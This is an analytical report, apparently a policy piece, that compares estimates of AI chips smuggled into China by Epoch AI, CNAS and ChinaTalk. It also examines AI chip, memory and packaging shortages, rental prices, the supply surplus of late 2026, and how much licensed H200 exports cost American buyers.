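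Cases reported since then may account for some of the hidden amount. In December 2026 prosecutors alleged that a Japanese front company had ordered more than 1,000 servers, and Tom's Hardware reported the Malaysian charges over 917 more. If each server held eight B200s, the two cases would total about 38,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about a twelfth of the hidden amount, assuming none of the servers were already in Epoch AI's table.

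### Counting from the sellers' side

Epoch AI estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. The method and most of the numbers come from an earlier model in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

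In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They assumed the true figure could be half or double, which gave a range of 38 to 150 vendors. They estimated that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The low end matches the average of about 200 a year in news reports, and the high end reflects the larger orders that some sellers described.

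Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips a year, and the high ends give 1.8 million. Taking the middle of each range, again using square roots, gives about 75 vendors selling 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 in total. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a vendor, so Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of chips pass through the market, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent, and scales up the total. In this example, that gives about 144,000 chips for 2024.

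The full simulation varies each vendor's sales separately, but also makes them all rise and fall with the market. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had tried to count them. It also raised the ceiling on sales during the months when the United States blocked the H20. The *Financial Times* had reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, had handled almost $400 million worth.

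The number of chips such sums bought depends on the price. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or $42,000 each, but says that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. One broker in its table sold $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a markup of 28 per cent, while another sold his for roughly twice what he paid. If resale prices were typically close to double, the $1 billion bought fewer than 24,000 chips.

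The number of chips per vendor is the weakest input. Reporters hear about unusually large orders, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. A chip that passes from a wholesaler to a smaller dealer can also be counted in both their sales. On the other hand, the biggest sellers may not advertise. Epoch AI's median for this side is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

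### Combining the two counts

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so counting from diversion and counting from sellers should give the same total. In each run, Epoch AI draws one total from each method and averages them, giving more weight to diversion because indictments give specific quantities. This produces its headline estimate of 660,000.

The combined median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though diversion has the greater weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and an occasional draw from either tail raises the average a lot. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect. It also acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval, since an extreme draw from one distribution is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other.

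That narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides have different causes. The two sides partly rely on the same evidence. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the table of resales, and journalists supplied much of the rest. If Epoch AI had picked one side at random in each run, the bottom of the interval would have fallen between 180,000 and 230,000, not at 290,000. Its statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 therefore seems too strong. On the diversion side alone, the chance of a total below 300,000 is roughly one in five.

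### The earlier estimates

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled have risen quickly. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described smuggling as limited. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that more than 12,500 chips would enter China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. By June 2025, their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000.

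ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the next estimate shortly after the first Supermicro charges. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The figures below are medians with 90 per cent intervals, and most come from Epoch AI's comparison.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
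| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on the type of chip than on the number. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30 per cent more chips than ChinaTalk but 54 per cent more computing power, because it assumes about half of them were B200s or B300s. The *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip, which supports assuming a high share of B200s, but no one has a reliable breakdown. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 per cent for Grunewald and Fist, who included more of the older A100s.

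ChinaTalk reached its total by adding Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 to its own 312,000 for 2025. This treats every chip in the 2024 estimate as an H100. Epoch AI, using the mix of chips Grunewald and Fist assumed, converts their figure to 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. ChinaTalk also seems to have calculated its range by adding the lower ends of the two years' intervals together and doing the same with the upper ends. That makes the range too wide unless both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

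Before the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025. The charges led its analyst to raise the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 per cent. He writes that the results are "most definitely not to be taken as gospel".

The three models share inputs, so they are not separate confirmations. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 number directly from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI uses their ranges for vendors and sales, and thanks them and ChinaTalk's analyst for feedback. All three models rely on the same few newspaper investigations, so if the reporters' sources exaggerated, every estimate is too high.

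Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, which implies roughly 100,000 chips across all the listings. They consider the data patchy and think some of the listings are probably fake. The listings are therefore weak evidence of the market's size, although they are good evidence that it existed.

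Their model also focused on small traders. It gave only a 20 per cent chance that cloud companies acting as fronts were also moving chips on a large scale in 2024. If they were, the model allowed for one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on at least 40 per cent. The operations alleged in connection with Supermicro and Megaspeed look much more like these fronts than like small traders, although most of the reported volume dates from 2025. A model built today would probably give large buyers more weight.

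Customs records provide the most independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, also published by Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap could arise if smugglers hid the shipments from Malaysian customs and their buyers declared them in China, where importing the chips is legal. At the $31,000 a chip implied by the Supermicro entry, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, more than a fifth of Epoch AI's total for those two years.

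Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, though. An importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records the next port, so servers that passed through Hong Kong could be part of the gap. The records also cover servers of all kinds. The gap makes an estimate in the hundreds of thousands of chips more believable, but it is too rough a measure to tell 400,000 from 700,000.

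### Did Epoch AI count some servers twice?

In April 2026 Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, as different firms with different suppliers, noting that Megaspeed reportedly bought directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, another server maker. The December indictment makes that separation less clear because it ties Megaspeed to the Supermicro defendants. According to The Straits Times, the indictment places Shao, Megaspeed's alleged financier, in the same $2.5 billion scheme.

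Even so, the table does not necessarily count any server twice. The Supermicro entry covers what Company-1 bought. The Megaspeed entry is the number of chips Megaspeed imported minus the number Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites. A server would appear in both only if Company-1 bought it, Megaspeed imported it and Nvidia then could not find it. A server that Company-1 sent straight to one of Megaspeed's customers in China would count only once.

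The Japanese order is the most specific link between the cases. Prosecutors allege that the front company was to buy the servers and ship them to Megaspeed, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). The servers could be among Megaspeed's missing hardware, but they may not be in the $2.5 billion, because the buyer was not Company-1, which is based in South-East Asia. Only some of them contained Blackwell chips, and even 1,000 servers with eight B200s each would be only 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the table's total.

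If all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips were also Company-1's, dropping them from the rough calculation above would lower the diversion estimate from about 600,000 to 430,000. The sellers' side would not change, so the combined figure would fall by less. But the new charges make it more likely that hardware bought for Megaspeed did go to China. If all 50,000 chips were separate and all of them arrived, the same calculation would give almost 800,000. Some overlap is possible, but the public evidence doesn't show any, and either result would be well inside Epoch AI's interval.

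### The share of world and Chinese computing power

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share is about as much computing power as xAI, one of the leading American AI companies, had at the time. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Three per cent is a small share, but larger than that phrase suggests.

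The smuggled chips matter far more to China. Epoch AI estimates that they make up about a third of the country's computing power, and the upper end of its interval is more than half.

These shares depend on what counts as Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that by early 2026 China had bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents legally from foreign companies and made 904,000 at home. It estimates that another 452,000 had been smuggled in, a quarter of the 1.8 million inside the country. Using Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling instead raises that share to a third.

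Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Including them brings the total to 2.8 million and lowers the smuggled share to 16 per cent. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, November 2026) put smuggled and rented chips together at almost half of China's computing power, close to the 52 per cent implied by ChinaTalk's figures.

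ChinaTalk also tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and again got 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring about the total. It does little to confirm the smuggling estimate, because an error there could easily be hidden by the much larger uncertainty about rented chips.

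Grunewald and Fist estimate lower shares for 2024. They put smuggled chips at about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent, and about 6 per cent of the power for inference. Blackwell chips had not yet arrived in quantity, and the estimates include as many as 1.1 million Huawei processors that could be assembled from parts made by TSMC.

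All of these shares count hardware that entered the country, whether or not it is in use. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, so more of them may be idle, although ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. But Chinese chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest, which would make smuggled Nvidia chips a larger share of China's useful computing power than of its nominal computing power.

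### Smuggling in 2026

The three models stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, and no comparable estimate for 2026 had appeared by early December. Epoch AI gives no forecast, but its median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times its figure for 2024. It attributes part of the increase to the blocking of the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to look for other chips.

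Some of the conditions behind the 2025 figure have changed in ways that should reduce smuggling. Prosecutors have broken up what was allegedly the largest scheme, Nvidia says it no longer supplies Megaspeed, and a few Chinese companies have been able to import H200s legally since August. However, Chinese buyers still have no legal way to import Blackwell chips, and the B300s in China Telecom's network suggest that even the newer versions are reaching China.

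The number of smuggled chips could fall without reducing the total computing power smuggled. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 280,000 smuggled chips provided as much computing power as 480,000 H100s. About 190,000 B200s would provide the same amount.

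## How scarce are AI chips for American and allied buyers?

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Losing that amount would matter little to buyers if manufacturers could quickly make more, but for most of 2026 they could not. TSMC was turning away orders for its most advanced logic wafers, and memory makers expected to fall short of demand for years. By early December, brokers were reporting unsold servers and cheaper long leases, but renting an Nvidia B200 for immediate use still cost about 40 per cent more than three months earlier.

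A chip shortage means that buyers willing to pay the going price can't get as many chips as they want, or have to wait for them. The fullest account of the shortage is CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), which concluded that chip production had become the tightest limit on building new computing power. CNAS favours strict export controls, and much of its evidence consists of remarks by executives, who gain when investors believe demand is strong. Its figures on factory use, memory prices and construction times are harder to dismiss.

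### Logic wafers

TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Its 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. These lines make Google's latest AI chip and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. TSMC makes the H200 and B200 on older 4-nanometre lines, so the 3-nanometre figures do not directly apply to the chips in most of the smuggling cases.

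In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its advanced processes was roughly three times what the company could produce. This was his impression of what customers were asking for, and customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. CNAS describes chip buyers double-booking orders after the pandemic, which left the manufacturers who expanded to meet those orders with idle capacity and large losses. Real demand in late 2025 could have been well below three times TSMC's advanced capacity and still have used all of it.

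Better evidence comes from large customers that got less than they wanted. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips. Google reportedly could not raise production enough to meet its 2026 targets. AI companies used to grow by outbidding smartphone makers for slots on existing production lines. But production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year, and AI companies have begun to reach the total capacity of some lines.

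A new plant usually takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, largely because of its clean rooms, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's first plant in Arizona is already producing 4-nanometre chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment. Customers booked the fourth plant's entire output before construction began, and they have booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028. In April 2026 Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. The servers that were unsold in December don't necessarily contradict him, because their chips come from wafers that TSMC began processing months earlier.

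### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in laptops and phones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 95 per cent of the world's supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a mid-2026 analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank.

According to CNAS, a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times as much wafer capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Each generation of AI chips carries more HBM, and by 2027 a single Nvidia processor could hold 384 gigabytes, nearly five times as much as an H100. The same wafers could instead produce 1,150 to 1,540 gigabytes of DRAM, enough for 72 to 96 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will consume 50 to 70 per cent of all memory chips produced in 2026.

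The price of some types of DRAM rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and the price of flash memory, used for long-term storage, rose by more than 300 per cent. Meta decided to run some of its older data centres for longer than planned because it could not buy new servers fast enough. Buyers cannot get some memory at any price because manufacturers have already committed their output under long contracts.

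The memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. They are now spending heavily, but Micron does not expect to open its two new Idaho plants until at least 2027, and SK Hynix's expansion is unlikely to relieve shortages before late that year. Intel's chief executive expects no relief until 2028, and SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill Testimony* (2 December 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg podcast, gives a more recent forecast that DRAM prices will peak in 2028 and halve by 2030. SK Hynix has an interest in customers believing that supply will stay short, but buyers' accounts agree with it. Apple and the carmaker Stellantis are already absorbing billions of dollars in higher costs. Of the three main components, memory has the best-documented shortage at the end of 2026.

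### Advanced packaging

Packaging capacity limited AI chip production in 2023. TSMC has since greatly expanded its capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging technology, and by May 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis was describing that capacity as "tight but easing", according to CNAS.

Even as the packaging shortage eases, it can hurt customers that reserved too little capacity. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of limited packaging. At the end of June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) still listed packaging, along with memory, as a growing problem for businesses that wanted AI chips or cloud services. But by spring, wafers and memory stacks were scarcer than packaging, and more packaging lines do not help without enough of both.

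### Why manufacturers did not build sooner

Spending on AI chips took off soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, yet TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Memory makers had reason to be cautious, because repeated cycles of overbuilding had bankrupted most of the more than 20 significant producers that existed in the 1990s. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and that a mistake would be a disaster for the company.

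Output is still rising quickly. In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million new AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 (up 61 per cent) and 23.3 million in 2027 (up 43 per cent). The shortage exists only because demand has grown even faster, so a slowdown in demand could end it well before the new plants open.

### What rental prices reveal

Companies buy most AI chips under private contracts, so the best public sign of scarcity is the hourly price of renting one. Using data from the price trackers SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data, CNAS found that an H100, which has been on the market since 2022, cost more to rent in May 2026 than it had several years earlier. Rental prices normally fall as a chip ages, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

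In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The advertised figure was preliminary and came from only 36 listings. At $2.74, an H100 rented around the clock earns about $24,000 a year before electricity and other costs. That is roughly three-quarters of the price of a new H200 in March, even though the H100 is two generations behind Nvidia's latest chip.

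Most of the later figures in the table come from the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which compiled them at the end of November from press reports, SemiAnalysis and the index provider Ornn. The early December B200 price comes from *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (CFi.CN, 2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site.

| Chip | What the figure measures | Price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
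| H100 | Transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | Higher in May 2026 than several years earlier |
| H100 | Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | Not given |
| H200 | Going market rate, late November | $6.53 | Down 16% since early November on Ornn's index |
| B200 | Ornn's index, early December | $8.92 | Up from $6.38 three months earlier, but about 9% below its November peak |
| B300 | Ornn's index, late November | Not given | Down 24% since mid-October |
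| Blackwell chips in small clusters | SpaceX's asking price, late November | $10 to $12 | Down from $15 to $15.50 |

In the table, an H200 rents for 2.4 times as much as an H100, and its better memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The sources may cover different contract lengths or types of provider, so changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between indexes.

The B200's price rose steeply in September and October, then fell slightly. CFi.CN reports that a cloud firm can recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. In that time, a B200 rented continuously at $8.92 an hour would bring in almost $59,000. Few equipment investments pay off so fast, which suggests that firms can't easily get more of these chips.

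High rents don't prove that chips themselves are scarce, because rent also covers the building, network and power supply. Rents would also be high if chips were plentiful but data centres with enough electricity were not. Manufacturers turning away orders is good evidence of a chip shortage in the first half of 2026, but the evidence from the end of the year is less clear.

### The surplus of late 2026

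Around the beginning of December, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. In its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which followed on 3 December, brokers who arrange chip deals described start-ups that seemed to have committed to renting more servers than they needed.

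*Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports one broker's claim that a well-known AI start-up was reselling spare capacity even though its main business brings in tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker expected AI firms to rent out their chips whenever they were not training a model. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) says that some long-term lease prices fell by 30 to 40 per cent within a few weeks, according to an earlier report by the same outlet, and that server makers were cutting prices and shortening delivery times. Shorter delivery times are the most direct sign that the queue was shrinking. But the sources are unnamed brokers, who see only part of the market.

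SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers, on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. In late November it cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants at about $5 an hour from early 2027. That decision does not mean Anthropic needs less computing power. The H200 is an older chip, Nvidia's next generation arrives in large numbers in 2027, and McKay notes that Anthropic had recently taken on spare capacity from SpaceX.

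On the same day as the report about resales, the news site TechCrunch found that rental indexes from SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn were holding fairly steady. Short-term rents can hold steady while long-term ones fall, because a customer who needs chips this month has to compete for those already running. A customer who signs a three-year lease is mostly paying for 2027 and later, when many more chips should be available. The fall in multi-year prices is therefore better evidence that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to ease than that it has already ended. The indexes mostly cover neoclouds, young firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, and leave out most of what the largest cloud companies do.

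SemiAnalysis expects some of the new supply to come from the November 2026 US rule on remote access, which would shift chips to the United States from data centres in South-East Asia. This would make chips easier to get in the United States even without a fall in world demand.

Demand may also be weakening. AI companies charge customers by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. McKay cites data from OpenRouter and Ramp, two firms that track spending, suggesting that total spending has stalled because use has not risen enough to make up for lower prices. According to Parekh, B200 rents rose 48 per cent after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. A company that rented B200s and whose prices fell as fast as Anthropic's would need nearly three times as many tokens from each hour of rental to cover the same share of its costs. Better software can provide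 some of that increase, but firms that can't keep up will presumably rent fewer chips.

### Electricity and money

According to CNAS, the most common limit on AI companies in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centres, not chips. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the bottleneck "goes back and forth". Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts can both be accurate, because the limit a company reaches first depends on its existing contracts.

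The limits on electricity and chip supply also affect each other. A company that expects to run short of electricity will not order chips it can't switch on. Manufacturers then see weaker demand and build less capacity. The power shortage of 2024 and 2025 may have contributed in this way to the chip shortage of 2026.

Electricity could again become a tighter limit than chips. CFi.CN reports concern that manufacturers will soon supply more chips than data centres can install. Unsold servers would then pile up while rents for chips already running stayed high. Brokers and rental indexes reported something close to this in early December. More Democrats in Congress are also proposing to restrict where companies can build data centres, or to impose a moratorium on construction. In the spring, however, some analysts cited by CNAS expected chips to remain the main limit in 2026 and beyond.

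A shortage of money would produce some of the same signs as a shortage of chips. On 15 October, Hoffman's *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) described growing fear and exasperation among the lenders financing the boom. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported similar worries among investors about neoclouds' debts.

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, pays about 7 per cent interest on most of its debt because the customers behind that debt have top credit ratings. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that by early November, buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds wanted 15 or 16 per cent, a difference of at least $80 million a year on $1 billion of borrowing. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, so some of the demand for its chips now depends on those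 guarantees. OpenAI has reportedly had trouble completing a funding round even after lowering the target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Companies still wanted chips even as credit tightened. Five days before Hoffman's article, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) described rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to obtain computing power. A company that can't borrow leaves the queue even if it could use the chips, and buyers with cash move up. Lenders' caution may therefore explain part of the December surplus.

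### Who gets the chips

Suppliers consider more than price when they allocate scarce chips. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers with a long record of reliable orders, such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. CSIS found that the largest cloud companies get priority for HBM and use multi-year contracts to secure future supply. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly for AI, which gives suppliers good reason to prioritize them.

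AI developers without their own cloud business depend on these companies or on neoclouds. In the spring, Anthropic tightened its limits on how much customers could use its models at busy times. Smaller companies have less bargaining power. Before SpaceX cut its prices, those renting small clusters of Blackwell chips paid roughly 25 to 55 per cent more than the new prices. The new prices are about what Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the cut has removed the premium for smaller companies, at least among SpaceX's own customers.

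Some start-ups had enough spare capacity to resell. Others, which rent chips from cloud firms and sell the use of them to their own customers, were finding it harder to get enough and had begun buying hardware, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Long contracts help explain the difference. A start-up that feared being left without chips had a reason to sign for more than it needed, and nobody else could use the idle chips until it resold them.

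Universities have the least money to spend on AI chips. The National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers access to computing power, has $30 million to operate through the 2026 fiscal year. At the mid-October transaction price, that would rent about 1,250 H100s for a year. CNAS calculates that private companies are investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar in the programme. Researchers would struggle to compete at that ratio even without a shortage, and rising rental prices reduce how much computing power a fixed grant can buy.

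### Buyers in allied countries

Allied buyers of Nvidia chips, such as companies in Germany, Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, compete with American buyers for the output of the same TSMC lines and the same three memory makers. CSIS reports that smaller companies, universities and even governments are less able to absorb the higher costs, but it does not compare allied buyers' waiting times or prices with those of American buyers. An allied buyer without a large long-term contract is probably in much the same position as a small American one.

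The direct evidence about allied companies mostly concerns memory. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms manufacturer, has said that demand for AI chips raised the cost of its base stations, and Stellantis, based in the Netherlands, is paying more for its components. Samsung is better protected because it makes memory for its own phones. These are effects of the AI boom on companies that buy ordinary chips, so they do not show how long an allied cloud firm waits for a B200.

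Counting chips by country can also misrepresent who uses them. CNAS supports large exports to allies partly because American AI companies need data centres there. A chip in the Gulf may be counted as allied supply even though an American company uses it.

South-East Asian buyers have faced shipment delays since November 2026. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four countries in the region, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with the new American rule. The delay therefore results from regulation, and it came as sellers elsewhere were struggling to find buyers.

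Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) predicts that Nvidia's suspension of shipments will slow data-centre construction across Southeast Asia. Chinese internet companies have been building there for the past two years, so some of the lost supply would have served them. But Malaysian and Thai companies with no Chinese customers also have to wait for servers until shipments resume.

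## Does a smuggled chip mean one fewer for American and allied buyers?

In the tight market of early 2026, each smuggled chip probably reduced the supply to other buyers by most of a chip. The reduction was probably smaller in 2024 and 2025, and by December 2026 it had become hard to judge. CNAS makes the stronger claim that chip allocation is zero-sum, meaning that any chip one buyer gains is lost to another. It applies this to both smuggling and licensed exports, so every smuggled chip would leave "fewer chips available for the United States and its allies".

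The answer depends on what would otherwise have happened to the chip. An American or allied company might have bought and used it. It might also have sat unsold in a warehouse or waited for a data centre with enough electricity, and in the long run Nvidia might never have made it. Smugglers' orders look like ordinary ones, so nobody can trace which buyer went without. The most careful public work on the question concerns licensed sales of the H200.

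### The test for licensed H200s

IFP designed its test for officials who decide on export licences. The test treats chips in stock differently from chips Nvidia has yet to make.

Exporting an H200 from a warehouse deprives American customers only if one of them would have bought it at the price offered to China. Chinese companies reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, which was below the American online price but above the $17,000 to $19,000 that some large customers paid, according to industry sources. Demand for the chip also seems to have been low. Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. By then it had about 700,000 H200s in stock, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million Blackwell chips.

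Yet H200s already running in data centres were fully booked, and the typical price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025. One explanation is that a company with limited electricity gets more computing power by waiting for B200s than by buying H200s, but still has good reason to rent out the H200s it already has. IFP finds only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock would take chips from Americans. A firmer answer would need the private prices and order books that BIS can demand from applicants.

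According to IFP, new production for China leaves fewer chips for American customers only if the Chinese and American orders need the same manufacturing input, that input is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have received the chips made with it. IFP judges that all three conditions very likely held in 2026 and calls the evidence strong.

The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, so Nvidia can choose which chip gets the next delivery. Competition for wafers takes effect more slowly. TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, but the company plans output well ahead and needs time to convert a line. The case that chips for China reduce supply for other buyers is weakest for packaging, because an American contractor, Amkor, reportedly packages most of the H200s meant for China, which reduces the load on TSMC's own lines. The chips might otherwise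 have gone to American buyers, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and its cloud companies were reporting long backlogs.

This test leaves out allied buyers because it follows the January 2026 licensing rule, which protects supply only for use in the United States. If an export to China delayed a Japanese company's order but no American orders, the exporter could still truthfully certify that it had met the rule's condition.

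### Nvidia's switch to Vera Rubin

In March 2026 Nvidia apparently made the trade-off that IFP describes. The *Financial Times* reported on 5 March that the company had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips. By then Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s. Beijing was restricting purchases of the H200 at the time, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026). The *Financial Times* relied on two people with knowledge of the matter, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately commented, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*.

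IFP and CNAS both treat the switch as direct evidence that H200s for China reduce the supply of better chips for Americans. The switch supports the view that American customers were next in line, since OpenAI and Google had confirmed orders for Vera Rubin. It is weaker evidence of how many chips those customers gained, because TSMC makes the two chips on different lines and they use different generations of memory, so Nvidia could not simply turn unfinished H200s into Rubins. None of the accounts gives a number of extra Rubins or a date for their delivery.

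The halt was also brief. On 17 March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026).

Few of these chips had reached mainland China months later. In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from the country (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Grunewald estimated in November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland legally since Washington allowed the sales. That is less than a sixth of what Nvidia had made by early March, excluding older stock and later production. Nvidia may have sold some of the others elsewhere. But a factory slot is used up when production begins, so American buyers can lose supply to a Chinese order even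 if the chips never arrive in China.

### Why an exported H200 can cost more than an H200

IFP also estimates how much computing power American customers lose. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200 needs eight. Making 100,000 H200s therefore takes 600,000 stacks, enough for 75,000 B200s.

A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H200. For each H200 it exports, the United States gives up three-quarters of a B200, or 3,375 trillion operations per second, which is about 1.7 times what China gains. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to fill its first Chinese orders from stock and ship another 1.3 million chips later in 2026. At IFP's ratio, making those 1.3 million chips would have reduced B200 production by up to 975,000.

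These are upper limits because they assume that memory constrains production and that its makers cannot produce more. The ratio would be lower if wafers were the constraint instead. A B200 has two computing dies, each about as big as the H200's single die, so 100,000 H200s would use as much silicon as about 50,000 B200s, and the ratio would be about 1.1.

The ratio of 1.7 does not apply to smuggling. It arises because Nvidia would make a weaker chip for China out of parts that could have gone into a stronger one. Smugglers instead obtain chips that Nvidia made for its ordinary customers. If a front company in Malaysia obtains a B200, other buyers lose at most that one chip, and China gains the same amount of computing power.

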